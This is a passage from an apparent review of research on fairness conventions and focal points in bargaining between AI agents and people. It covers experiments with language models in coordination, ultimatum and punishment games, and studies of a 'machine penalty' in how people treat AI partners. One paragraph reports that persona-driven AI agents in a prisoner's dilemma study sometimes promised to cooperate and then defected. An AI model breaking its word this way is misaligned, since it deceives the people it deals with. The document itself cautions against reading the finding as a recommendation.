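| Observationally augmented self-play | A small sample | Needs a new sample and new training | Needs a new sample and new training |
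| Human-regularised learning | Enough to model human play | Needs a new model | Old anchor holds the agent back |
| Inequity-averse reward | None, unless the designer fits a and b to people | Same formula, if the agent can compare payoffs | Preference stays the same |
| Varied partners | None required | Needs a new population | Agent can adapt if it trained with the new convention |

Inequity aversion transfers most easily because its formula applies wherever an agent can see what everyone receives, but it captures only one idea of fairness. Although observationally augmented self-play can learn any convention the group follows, it learns them for particular situations. An agent that has seen people split 10 dollars equally still can't predict whether they would choose equal payoffs or the largest total in the lopsided concert game. To apply a rule across games, the agent would need to represent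 the rule itself, for example as a written principle.

Agents that have learned a norm well have the most trouble when it changes. Suppose people used to ask an agent for half of 10 dollars but now ask for 6 because they think they contributed more. The agent can demand 5 and get nothing, or demand 4 and get 4. Suppose also that its model of human play still assigns 99% probability to demanding 5 and 1% to demanding 4, and that λ sets how strongly the agent is held to that model. With λ = 1, the agent demands 4 only 36% of the time. With λ = 0.5, it demands 4 97% of the time. Both figures assume the agent already knows that people now ask for 6. If it still expects them to ask for 5, it will keep demanding 5 at any λ and treat each failed deal as a rare mistake by the other side.

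## What language models treat as focal and fair

A large language model learns to predict human writing, so it may pick up human conventions without the special data that other agents need. But human writing also contains conflicting conventions, number puzzles and textbook solutions to bargaining games. A model that can describe an equal split, a proportional split and a selfish player's best reply still has to choose the one its partner will use.

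### Matching each other and matching people

Aharon and colleagues gave more than 20 language models the 28 questions that Bardsley and colleagues had used in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each question had three versions: pick any option, guess what a partner would pick, or try to pick the same option as the partner. The main comparison covers Meta's Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2 and 2.5, all from 2024, and OpenAI's GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, from 2025. Each model answered each question 90 times, with the options in three orders.

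The scores below are the coordination index multiplied by the number of options. Random choices score about 1, and with five options, complete agreement scores 5. For the "culture" columns, the researchers told the models to think like a person from the city.

| Questions and task | People | Llama | Llama, culture | Qwen | Qwen, culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 2.34 | 1.77 | 2.98 |
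| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 2.59 | 1.92 | 2.80 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 2.48 | 1.99 | 2.47 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.66 | 2.14 | 2.31 |

The models mostly agreed with each other more than people did, but much of that agreement has little to do with trying to coordinate. When asked only to pick, people followed their own tastes and gave varied answers, while models from the same family gave similar ones. When the task changed from picking to coordinating, people's scores rose by 0.73 in Amsterdam and 0.98 in Nottingham, but neither model family's score rose by more than 0.29 with the plain prompt.

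When Aharon and colleagues pooled all seven models, people did better than the models on the Nottingham questions that required guessing or coordinating. They write that people also did better than models from a single family, but the Llama scores in their table contradict that.

People and models often chose different answers. One Nottingham question offered Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. When people had to match, most chose Saturday night, while the models split between two options. In another question, most people chose "win money" over winning champagne, chocolate, a trophy or nothing, but the models most often chose chocolate. Among the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people guessing a partner's choice favoured 2000. Many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number among them.

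Models can score well with each other while choosing differently from people. Given Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people converged on Florida, while the models tended to take whichever option came first. When the researchers told the models to look for the option most unlike the others, they chose Ontario, the only one outside the United States, and scored 2.86, almost the same as the people's 2.88. But a model that chooses Ontario earns nothing when paired with a person who chooses Florida.

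The culture prompt helped more. It raised the models' score on the question about days of the week to 4.74, because nearly all of them chose Saturday night. The plain prompt described the partner as another language model, while the culture prompt described a human from the same city, so part of the gain may have come from telling the models that their partner was human. Local knowledge can also mislead, as when GPT-oss-120B, given the culture prompt, often chose 1978, the year Nottingham Forest won the football league.

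Aharon and colleagues also combined the answers of people and GPT-oss-120B into mixed groups. With the plain prompt, these groups scored 0.87 lower than people alone when coordinating on the Nottingham questions (about 1.31 instead of 2.18). In a group that is half people and half models, half of the pairs are mixed, a quarter are two people, and a quarter are two models. If the models matched each other only as often as chance, the mixed pairs would have scored about 1.03, and if the models matched more often, the mixed pairs would have scored lower. A person and GPT-oss-120B therefore matched about as often as two random choices would, or less. The culture prompt reduced the gap between mixed groups and people alone to 0.49 in Nottingham and 0.09 in Amsterdam.

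To see what attracted people and models, the researchers had GPT-5.2 label the options as unique, extreme, central or the only one lacking some property. On the Nottingham questions, people's choices were spread across most of these features, while GPT-oss-120B mostly chose central options. The labels are only rough evidence because they reflect a language model's judgement of what stands out.

More reasoning did not help. GPT-oss has low, medium and high reasoning settings, and the higher ones sometimes lowered its score. The 120B model often wrote a long argument and then chose the first option in the list, which does not help it coordinate with a partner who sees the list in a different order.

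### Dividing discs on a board

Unlike the Amsterdam and Nottingham questions, the Bargaining Table involves a conflict of interest. In this relative of the disc game that Isoni and colleagues used, two players each assign every disc on a board to one player or the other. If they agree on a disc, the chosen player gets its value. If they disagree, both lose 20% of its value. Aharon and colleagues matched GPT-oss-120B with choices that 93 university students had made in an earlier experiment. The table gives total earnings over ten boards when different players took the blue side.

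| Blue player | Blue's total | Student's total | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another student | 23.8 | 27.6 | 51.5 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 29.1 | 31.7 | 60.8 |
| Fixed rule: each disc to the nearer player | 31.7 | 33.9 | 65.6 |
| Fixed rule: every disc to blue | 37.5 | −11.1 | 26.4 |

GPT-oss-120B earned more for both sides than a student did, and it behaved much like the rule that gives each disc to the nearer player. The greedy rule earned even more for blue, because it got every disc the students conceded and incurred only a small penalty on the rest, while the students could only lose. A principal who cared only about its own total would have preferred the greedy rule, at least until people noticed and stopped conceding. Telling GPT-oss-120B to maximise its own payoff did not make it play like the greedy rule, and it earned slightly less than before.

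The model's size mattered more than how long it reasoned. Students averaged 32.0 against the 120B model and 18.8 against the 20B model.

### Two "natural" codes

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* examines models that different companies built separately. Its simplest test is a game called Cat and Dog, in which both players receive the same reward. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, which a wall hides from Bob. Bob has to name the animal, but he can see only a light bulb that Alice may turn on. Alice can also give up some of the reward to remove the wall.

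| What happens | Shared reward |
|---|---|
| Alice ends the game at once | 1 |
| Alice removes the wall and Bob names the animal he sees | −5 + 10 = 5 |
| Alice uses the light and Bob guesses correctly | 10 |
| Alice uses the light and Bob guesses wrongly | −10 |
| Alice uses the light and Bob declines to guess | 0.5 |

"On means cat" and "on means dog" are equally good codes if both players use the same one. Suppose Alice expects Bob to guess, and thinks he will read the light as she intends with probability q. Using the light is worth 10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10 on average, which is more than the safe 5 from removing the wall only if q is above 75%. Two strangers have no reason to be that confident, so Alice should remove the wall.

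In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, wrote in its reasoning that nothing favoured either code, but then matched "on" with "cat" on the grounds that an action usually goes with the first option. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, treated the light as an active warning and called "light on = dog" the "natural convention". Each reason reflects a real pattern in human writing, but there are too many such patterns, and a model that finds one can easily mistake it for the only one. Models also often use alphabetical order, but the order reverses in German, where *Hund* comes before *Katze*.

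Gemini 3 Pro was unusual in using its code consistently enough to succeed with copies of itself. Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −0.75 with its own copies. It usually turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob could learn nothing from the light. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time. When told that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the wall only about 5% of the time and, like Grok, began to turn the light on for both animals.

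Newer and larger models were not reliably better. Two small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually made the safe choice. Among models from 2026, raising reasoning effort from low to high increased the share of trials in which the model removed the wall from 6% to 11% for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 26% to 49% for Grok 4.5, and from 0% to 74% for Claude Opus 5. Longer reasoning helped these models, but it did not help GPT-oss on the Amsterdam and Nottingham questions. One possible reason is that careful reasoning can find the safe option in Cat and Dog, but logic can't reveal that people will say Florida.

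Labels can also lead models to choose a lower payoff. In another test, models wrote programs to play a game in which two agents could match by both choosing a lever worth 1.01 or both choosing a slightly less valuable one marked with a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payoff. Either cue would have let the agents match if both had used it.

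### A shared statement of principles

The same researchers propose a short text, called a coordination-friendly definition, that developers would agree on in advance and include in every agent's instructions. Under this definition, an agent should check whether its plan relies on a code that could be swapped for an equivalent one, or on a division of roles that could be reversed, and avoid the plan if it does. The definition doesn't assign a meaning to any signal.

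In Cat and Dog, this rules out both uses of the light and leaves the wall. Every pairing of Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 played five games. Averages ranged from −1 to 7 without the text, but every pairing averaged exactly 5 with it. Showing the models worked examples of good coordination in other games was much less effective, and some pairings still averaged −1.

The text also keeps agents from building conventions together. In a ten-round version of the game, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 averaged 95.8 and 82.7 with their own copies without the text, because a pair that finds a working convention can keep using it. With the text, both took the safe 5 in every round and finished with 50. The text was less helpful to agents that wrote a program in advance, and it did not improve scores in a small version of Hanabi.

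By the same test, an agent dividing 10 dollars with someone in an identical position could safely demand 5 but should avoid demanding 6, because the roles could be reversed. Like other-play, the test is less useful with people, because it steers an agent away from labels such as "heads". Some games, such as Bach or Stravinsky, have no safe option because one side has to give way.

*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) included that game, under the name Battle of the Sexes, in a test of 13 models. Two copies of a model each chose once without communicating, and both knew they were copies. A score of 0 means they did as well as in the mixed equilibrium, and 1 means they reached the highest possible total payoff. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.47 and 0.60. With the payoffs of 3 and 2 from the concert example, that corresponds to meeting about 72–79% of the time, compared with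 48% in the mixed equilibrium.

Several small models did far worse than the equilibrium. Gemma 4 e4B scored −0.88, which on the same payoffs means the two copies met only about 6% of the time, as would happen if each nearly always insisted on its own favourite. Identical reasoning helps two copies when they need to do the same thing, but here one has to insist and the other has to yield. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the strongest model overall and reached the highest total in five of the seven types of game. The other ten models included Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2, Mistral 7B, Phi-4-Mini and DeepSeek-R1 14B, and size did not predict which did well.

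### Punishing a slightly unequal split

When one side has to accept less, what the players consider fair matters as well as what stands out to them. Some of the strictest behaviour comes from experiments in which the model has no share in what is being divided. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,017 people with the same number of agents from each of four models: GPT-3.5 Turbo (January 2024), o3-mini (January 2025), DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) and DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025).

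Each participant watched one player divide 30 points with another. The split was either equal or favoured the first player, from 16–14 up to 20–10. The participant had 10 points and could spend between 0 and 9 of them to reduce the first player's earnings to nothing. Doing so earned the participant nothing and did not compensate the player who had received less.

People punished more as the split became more unequal and less as punishment became more expensive. The models reacted almost as if splits were only equal or unequal. Their punishment rate jumped between 15–15 and 16–14 and then stayed high. The odds of punishing were about 12 times as high for o3-mini as for people, and about 45 times as high for DeepSeek-R1. Cost deterred the models less than it deterred people, and GPT-3.5 even punished more when punishment cost more. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, responded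 to cost more like people than the other models did.

The setup encouraged some of this severity. Liu and colleagues gave each agent the age, gender and personality scores of a real participant, and asked it to rate its emotions before deciding. When they left out the emotion ratings in a second experiment, punishment fell among both people and models, and it fell more for three of the models than for people, with o3-mini the exception. These models may therefore punish less in an ordinary negotiation, where nobody asks how they feel. People also risked very little, since a point was worth a hundredth of a yuan, and the models risked nothing.

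### Accepting almost any offer

*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni, 2025) tested Google's Gemma-7B, a small model from 2024, in the ultimatum game with totals from 2 to 10. As a responder, the model accepted almost any positive offer. As a proposer, it offered an average of 46–48% of the total in versions where the players had male or female names.

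Corazzini and colleagues fitted the Fehr–Schmidt model to these choices. They report a value of 0.454 for a, the dislike of being behind, and attribute it to the acceptance threshold. But this value is inconsistent with the threshold. A responder who accepts 1 out of 10 ends up 8 behind the proposer, so accepting has a utility of 1 − 8a, which is at least zero only if a is 0.125 or less. A responder with a = 0.454 would refuse anything below about 24% of the total, including offers of 1 and 2 out of 10.

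Smaller totals allow higher values of a, because a responder who accepts 1 out of 3 is only 1 behind. But the average of the upper limits for totals from 3 to 10 is only about 0.34, and the article does not show how 0.454 was calculated. Accepting every offer also sets only an upper limit on a, so Gemma's choices are equally consistent with a = 0, which would mean that it gave no weight to being behind.

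The estimate for b, the dislike of being ahead, is 0.542 and comes from Gemma's offers. It is also unreliable, because a proposer may offer nearly half only to avoid a refusal. The article's conclusion that Gemma minds being ahead more than being behind, the reverse of the usual human pattern, therefore rests on weak estimates, and the finding that Gemma accepts low offers is better supported.

### Giving chips away

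*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* found a similar readiness to concede in a less familiar game. Players in groups of three each started with 10 chips of every colour. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player had private values between 10 cents and a dollar for the other colours. Players took turns offering chips of one colour for chips of another, and the other two could accept or refuse. The researchers ran the game with 216 people, then repeated it from the same starting positions with the May 2024 versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

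People usually proposed trades of about one chip for one chip. Such a trade looks fair but can divide the gain very unevenly. Suppose a green chip is worth 50 cents to both players, and a blue chip is worth 90 cents to the proposer and 45 to the responder. If the proposer swaps a green chip for a blue one, the proposer gains 40 cents and the responder gains 5. But because the players' values were private, the number of chips was the only quantity that everyone could compare, as in the chip version of Roth's game.

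The models often offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes five for one, and some of their proposals would have left them worse off. Other copies of the model accepted most of these trades, while people refused more of each other's offers. In the version with three colours, GPT-4o still captured 62% of the largest possible total gain, compared with 59% for people. Gemini 1.5 Pro captured only 42–45% across the versions. The models also gave chips away early and then lacked the ones they needed for better trades later.

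People traded only with people and models only with models, so the difference in refusals does not show that people's offers were less acceptable than the models'. GPT-4o might have accepted the offers that people refused, and people might have responded to GPT-4o's generosity by asking for more.

### Differences between developers and generations

GPT-4o and Gemma-7B may not represent other models, or even their own later versions. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games. They included six Claude models (Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6), eight from OpenAI (GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5.4) and six from Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash to 3.1 Pro). The other five were DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.3, Ministral 14B and Qwen 3.5 Flash. All date from 2024 to early 2026.

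Scores in coordination games, including Battle of the Sexes, were fairly similar, ranging from 0.62 to 0.85. In games such as the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and a model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation rate than its size or generation.

Cooperation also changed sharply between versions. The cooperation rate of Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3. OpenAI's rate fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. GPT-5 Nano cooperated only 1.5% of the time, but it is smaller than GPT-4o Mini and so a less close match. The much larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, so the decline did not affect all of OpenAI's models.

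These cooperation rates are a poor guide to how a model divides money. Models that cooperated more did not demand less in bargaining, and when models played each other, average demands stayed between 32% and 51% of the total. In the ultimatum game, the Claude models offered 40–50%, close to the human average of 40%. When both players named a sum at once, as in the ten-dollar game, the Claude models demanded only 32–41%. Two such players would leave between 18% and 36% of the money unclaimed. A person who asked such a model for half would get it, with some money left over. OpenAI's newest models offered less and demanded more.

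The estimates for individual frontier models are imprecise because Affonso ran each model only once against each fixed strategy in each game. But the changes between versions are large enough that a company replacing its agent's model should not assume the new one will bargain like the old one. For the same reason, results for Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol are a poor guide to how their successors will bargain.

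### Why the results conflict

Models that judged a division between others gave the harshest results, while those that responded to an offer made to them gave the most lenient. Developers train models to be agreeable, which could make them give way when their own share is at stake but still apply a strict rule when they judge others. The evidence for this is indirect because Liu and colleagues did not test Gemma, and Corazzini and colleagues did not test DeepSeek-R1. Affonso's data could help separate the effect of the role from the effect of the model, because the 38 games include the ultimatum game, the dictator game and third-party punishment.

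The effect of wording is easier to establish because some researchers changed the wording while keeping the payoffs the same. Asking for emotion ratings increased punishment. Translating Cat and Dog into German or replacing "on" and "off" with "red" and "blue" changed how often models removed the wall. People's fairness norms also depend on context, but a partner would struggle to predict a bargaining agent whose threshold changes with the language of its instructions.

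Models' training data also describes many of these games. Texts on the ultimatum game often give both the textbook solution and the experimental results. Gemma-7B's behaviour fits a mixture of the two, since it accepted offers like the textbook's selfish player but made offers like a person. Liu and colleagues similarly suspect that their models applied a learned rule, "punish unfairness", as if the task had a correct answer.

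Famous games are difficult to disguise. Affonso replaced "cooperate" and "defect" with arbitrary letters, but a model could still recognise the standard prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 0, 1, 3 and 5. The chip game was new, so GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro could not have been repeating published results when they gave chips away. This makes their concessions better evidence of a general habit than Gemma's acceptance of 1 out of 10. Two newer models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, could not reliably propose a valid trade in the chip game.

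## How people treat an AI that bargains

An agent that follows a human convention perfectly can still fail to reach a deal if people bargain differently with a machine. An equal split can coordinate the two sides only if each expects the other to insist on half and no more. For it to work as a norm, the person must also think that half is the right share for the machine, or for the principal it represents.

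Bargaining with an AI agent can fail without any ill will if a person misjudges which offers the agent will accept. In the Arbital data, proposers did best by offering 5 dollars out of 10, which earned them 4.80 on average. But a proposer who thinks an AI agent accepts 3 dollars at least 69% of the time expects to earn more by offering 3 (0.69 × 7 = 4.83). If the agent accepts low offers only as often as people do, it will reject more than half of these offers, and both sides will get nothing.

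Researchers call it a machine penalty when people treat a partner they believe is a machine worse than a human partner who behaves the same way. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) covers 162 studies that compared human partners with artificial ones that performed equally well. People behaved less generously towards the artificial partners and showed less moral concern about them, but trusted them about as much as the human ones. The literature search ended in February 2024, so the review probably includes little work on recent language models.

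### Computers' offers and cooperative machines

In *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game* (2003), Sanfey and colleagues found that people reacted less strongly to low offers from a computer than to low offers from a person. They argued that a computer's offer is less insulting because a computer has no intentions. But in a 2025 experiment by Borthakur and colleagues, cited in Niszczota and Antoniou's *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), people were more likely to reject a low offer if it came from an AI agent, and less likely to reject a high one.

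People are also more willing to take advantage of a cooperative machine than of a cooperative human. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, found that people expected AI agents to be as cooperative as humans but cooperated less with them, though only when cooperating less served their own interests. This suggests that people would rarely exploit a machine in a game like pure coordination, where nobody gains by failing to cooperate, but would do so more in bargaining, where they gain by taking more from the machine.

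The clearest evidence comes from a game in which the first player can end the game with 30 points each or let the second player choose. The second player can then give both players 70, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. Among Americans in the second role, 75% chose 70 each when the first player was human, but only 34% did when it was an AI agent. Different expectations about how the partner would act can't explain this gap, because the second players already knew that their partner had cooperated, and their own choice ended the game.

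Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, repeated the experiment in Japan, where the figures were 66% and 56%. The difference was not statistically significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a moderate gap. Japanese players who exploited an AI agent in this game or a prisoner's dilemma rated their guilt at an average of 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 for Americans. Players were told that the AI agent could earn points, but not that any person would receive the money, so some may have thought that exploiting it hurt nobody. The data also date from 2021 or earlier, before most people had talked to a capable chatbot.

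### Human players with an AI label

An AI agent may negotiate differently from a person, so it is hard to tell whether people are reacting to its behaviour or to the fact that it is an AI. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, separated the two by deceiving their participants. Their 2,234 players, all in the United States, saw each opponent labelled "Human" or "AI", but every player was a person. Players didn't know their own labels.

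Players bargained in groups of three over 12 points. They moved around a grid where each cell represented a way to divide the points, and a deal became final when at least two players had stayed on the same cell for ten seconds. The third player could join them or be left with nothing. Each point was worth 25.5 pence at the start of a round and lost value steadily until it reached zero after two minutes. The groups and labels stayed the same for ten rounds, and one randomly chosen round determined each player's bonus.

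The table shows average earnings per round in pence, counting rounds in which a player was left out as zero.

| Labels in the group | Players labelled Human | Players labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Three Human | 80.5 | – |
| Two Human, one AI | 88.2 | 65.9 |
| One Human, two AI | 87.3 | 75.6 |
| Three AI | – | 76.8 |

Across the mixed groups, players labelled AI earned 72.5 pence and those labelled Human earned 87.9, a difference of about 18%. Players labelled AI were part of the final deal in 83.5% of rounds, compared with 88.2% for players labelled Human. When included, they earned 87.3 pence on average, compared with 99.6 for players labelled Human. Godazgar and colleagues attribute 71% of the gap to these worse terms and 29% to exclusion. By contrast, exclusion accounted for most of the gap between women and men in an earlier experiment by Baranski and colleagues with the same bargaining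 structure.

The difference already appeared in the opening offers. Players labelled Human who faced one opponent of each kind offered 3.33 points to the Human and 2.39 to the AI, and kept 6.28. Those who faced two Humans offered each about 3.02 and kept 5.96, while those who faced two AIs offered each about 2.50 and kept 7.00. So proposers gave some of what they withheld from an AI to the other opponent and kept the rest.

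Players labelled AI also earned about 11.7 pence less in deals that all three players accepted. They may have accepted these terms because the other two could close a deal without them. Someone who checked only whether the player labelled AI had agreed would have missed most of the penalty.

Half of the groups read that the AI players were autonomous agents trained on human play. The other half read that some players might have delegated their decisions to such an agent. The gap was 16.0 pence with the first description and 14.8 pence with the second. The possibility that an AI represented a person therefore reduced the gap only slightly, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a larger effect. The 90% confidence interval includes a reduction of 7.2 pence, nearly half the gap, and the researchers' test for a negligible difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051).

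Because of the deception, the experiment measures only how people react to the label. It can't show how they would treat a real agent that demanded only 35% of the money or explained its offers. About 9% of players said afterwards that they had doubted whether the AI players were really AI, which probably reduced the measured gap.

### What people consider appropriate

People might offer an AI less because they think the norm of equal division doesn't cover it. Niszczota and Antoniou tested part of this idea with a coordination game. Participants rated how socially appropriate an action was on a four-point scale and could earn a bonus by choosing the rating that most other participants chose. This gave them an incentive to report what they thought was the shared view rather than their own opinion.

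In the first experiment, 1,153 people in Britain rated every way of dividing 10 pounds in a dictator game. The dictator was either a person or a language model to which a person had delegated the decision. People rated the equal split highest on average in both cases, but they judged the model more harshly than the person for giving any amount from 0 to 7 pounds. On a scale from −1 to 1, the model's ratings were 0.21 lower for giving 4 pounds and 0.20 lower for giving 5. The lower rating for an equal split suggests that some people objected to the delegation itself as well as to stinginess.

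The second experiment asked 1,505 Americans how appropriate it was to reject each possible offer in the ultimatum game. Participants found it about as appropriate for a person to reject a low offer from a language model as one from another person, but more appropriate to reject an offer of 6 or more out of 10 if it came from a model. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people dislike it when a model gives away too much of its principal's money. People might therefore disapprove of the chip-trading models that offered five chips for one, even if they stood to gain from the trade.

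Other participants rated a language model's rejection of a person's offer, and their ratings did not differ significantly from those for a human responder. Niszczota and Antoniou conclude that people don't object to machines enforcing fairness norms. They had expected lower ratings for the model, because a machine's refusal might seem to lack social meaning and people might expect a tool to accept whatever it gets.

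This is encouraging for an agent with a strict acceptance threshold, like those in the models of mixed populations. It shows that people allow the refusal, but not that a refusal would change what they offer. The experiment also did not test whether people think it acceptable to offer an AI less than half, the judgement most relevant to the low offers in Godazgar's groups.

### Agents that match human partners

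The machine penalty can disappear if the agent behaves in the right way. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, ran an experiment with 1,152 participants who played prisoner's dilemmas, with a new partner in each round. Before choosing, the two players exchanged messages twice. Participants knew whether they were dealing with people or machines. The machines were language models with one of three personas:

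- a cooperative agent tried to help its partner;
- a selfish agent cared only about its own payoff;
- a fair agent balanced its own interest against the common interest, with slightly more weight on its own.

People cooperated with fair agents about as often as with other people. They cooperated less with cooperative agents, which almost always cooperated, and least with selfish ones. Fair agents occasionally promised to cooperate and then didn't, but people broke their own promises to them less often than their promises to cooperative or selfish agents.

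Beliefs about other people help to explain the result. After the game, participants could earn a bonus by guessing how often others in the same situation had cooperated. Guesses were highest among people who played with fair agents, and a participant's guess was the best predictor of how often that participant had cooperated. This fits Bicchieri's account, in which people follow a norm if they believe enough others do. Participants who played with the cooperative agents were split over whether others would return the kindness or exploit it, and an agent that is always nice doesn't show people which response is normal.

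Wang and colleagues also report that cooperation was highest with agents that sometimes broke promises. This finding pools three personas that also differed in what they wrote and how intelligent they seemed, so it does not show that an agent should break promises. It is more useful for bargaining to know that agents did not earn equal treatment by always giving way. Models that accept almost any offer may have the same problem once people know they do this.

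An AI's role can also be hard to see in a group. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) grouped three people with a computer-controlled player labelled either human or AI. In each of ten rounds, everyone received 100 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pot, which grew by half before the group shared it equally. Each token in the pot returned 1.5 tokens to the group but only 0.375 to its contributor.

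The 236 participants contributed almost the same amount whichever label they saw. The estimated difference was 0.4 tokens, and the researchers could rule out a difference of more than 5. Participants in both conditions also gave similar answers about what others contributed and what people ought to contribute. Mutzner and colleagues call this "bounded normative equivalence" because it may depend on players seeing only the group's total.

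A serious limit of this result is that people may hardly have noticed what the computer player did, since their contributions barely changed even when it gave everything or nothing. They also could not withhold money from the AI without withholding it from the two other people. In Godazgar's game, by contrast, a proposer could take points from the AI alone. The two results are compatible if people apply a group norm to an AI when they can't single it out, and treat it worse when they can.

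Experience could also reduce the penalty. Godazgar and colleagues cite *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025), in which the effect of disclosing that a partner was AI changed as players repeatedly chose partners and learned from the results. In Godazgar and colleagues' own experiment, the gap did not clearly shrink over ten rounds. But players could not leave their group, and the "AI" players were actually people, so they had no special reliability for others to discover.

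### When other people may be using AI

AI can affect bargaining even when every decision-maker is human. In *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, Atella-Suri and Kube (2026) studied people who were not allowed to use AI. One set of 81 participants knew that the ban applied to everyone in their group, while another 80 knew that some of the others might be using AI to decide.

One of their two games was a problem of equilibrium selection. Each of four players had 20 hours to divide between a private project and a joint one. A player who put g hours into the joint project earned

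20 − g + 1.6 × (the smallest number of hours that anyone put in).

Each player earns 32 coins if everyone puts in 20 hours and 20 coins if everyone puts in none. Any number of hours in this range is an equilibrium if all four choose it, because putting in more than the others wastes coins and putting in less loses 1.6 coins for every coin saved. All four prefer 20 hours, but to reach it each has to trust the other three to choose it too.

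Average effort fell from 12.6 hours to 10.4 when AI use was possible, although Atella-Suri and Kube had expected it to help because an AI adviser might point out the best equilibrium. Participants also expected fewer hours from others (9.4, down from 11.4) and considered fewer hours appropriate (8.9, down from 11.0). In a separate game about contributing to a common pot, contributions fell by about 22%, from 9.5 tokens to 7.4, and participants thought others would consider a smaller contribution appropriate.

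About 85% of participants in both conditions still raised their effort when they knew the others had put in more. So they remained willing to follow the group but were less confident that its members would put in high effort. They also felt less close to group members who might be using AI.

Whether this pessimism was justified depends on which model the others consulted. The researchers described the effort game to each of two chatbots 100 times. ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended 0 hours 81 times, while Gemini 3 Fast recommended all 20 hours 95 times. A player who knows only that others may have consulted an AI can't tell which advice they got.

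The effects are modest and, with about 80 people in each condition, uncertain. They also differ from an earlier result that Atella-Suri and Kube describe. Dvorak and colleagues found that fairness, trust and coordination suffered when people knew that a language model was making their partner's decisions, but not when they were unsure. If suspicion alone is enough to cause these problems, the spread of AI advice could weaken conventions between people who never use it.

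### Whether "AI" is itself a cue

The low offers to players labelled AI have at least three possible explanations. People may care less about what an AI receives. They may expect it to accept less. Or they may use the label to decide who gets the smaller share, much as people used the labels "man" and "woman" in Holm's experiment. In that case, people would offer an AI less because they expect everyone else to, even if they have nothing against machines and don't think they are soft bargainers.

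Godazgar and colleagues did not test whether the label works as a cue, so that idea is an inference. It fits the finding that the gap was largest when a single AI faced two Humans, who could both see which player was the odd one out. When players labelled Human had one opponent of each kind and closed a deal with only one of them, they chose the other Human 63% of the time. But a preference for people would produce the same pattern. The lower offers that players labelled AI made to other AIs don't help decide between these explanations, because those players didn't know their own label and presumably thought of themselves as human.

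A focal point also has to stand out to both sides, and the players labelled AI could not see the label that put them at a disadvantage. At most, the label could have coordinated the other two players, with the third giving way after seeing their offers. In the all-AI groups, each player saw two AIs and could have felt entitled to the largest share. If all three had insisted on it, delay would have cost them a lot of money, but they earned only about 5% less than the all-Human groups. People seem to have tried for more against players labelled AI and settled for less when those players resisted.

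The other two explanations have more direct support. The Americans who took all 100 points from a cooperative AI agent had no reason to worry about its response, so their choice suggests lower moral concern. Atella-Suri and Kube's results suggest lower expectations, because most participants were still willing to match others' effort but predicted less of it. In neither experiment did participants have to agree on how to divide a sum, so it remains unclear how much each explanation contributes to the gap in bargaining.

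Three changes to Godazgar's experiment would help to separate the explanations:

- **Remove the opponents' power to refuse.** If proposers could simply impose a division, they would have no need to coordinate or to predict a response. A gap that remained would point to lower moral concern.
- **Ask for predictions.** Players could earn a bonus for correctly guessing the smallest share each opponent would accept. If they guessed lower for AIs, and the gap vanished once they learned that the true thresholds were the same, expectations would be the main cause.
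- **Show everyone all the labels, including their own.** If the label is a cue, players who know that others see them as AI should ask for less, and groups should agree faster. Lower moral concern on the part of the other players would not by itself make them ask for less.

The researchers could also vary who receives the AI's earnings. Godazgar's second description mentioned delegation, but showing players a named person who gains or loses money would be a better test of moral concern. If the gap persisted, and players predicted the same thresholds for humans and AIs, the evidence that the label acts as a cue would be much stronger.

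## Testing whether an agent follows a fairness convention

Changing one feature of a game at a time can also reveal why an AI agent divides money as it does. An agent that offers a person 5 dollars out of 10 may be following a norm it believes people share. It may instead prefer equal payoffs, expect people to refuse anything less, or repeat an answer common in its training data. All four kinds of agent make the same offer until the game changes.

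### One offer, four explanations

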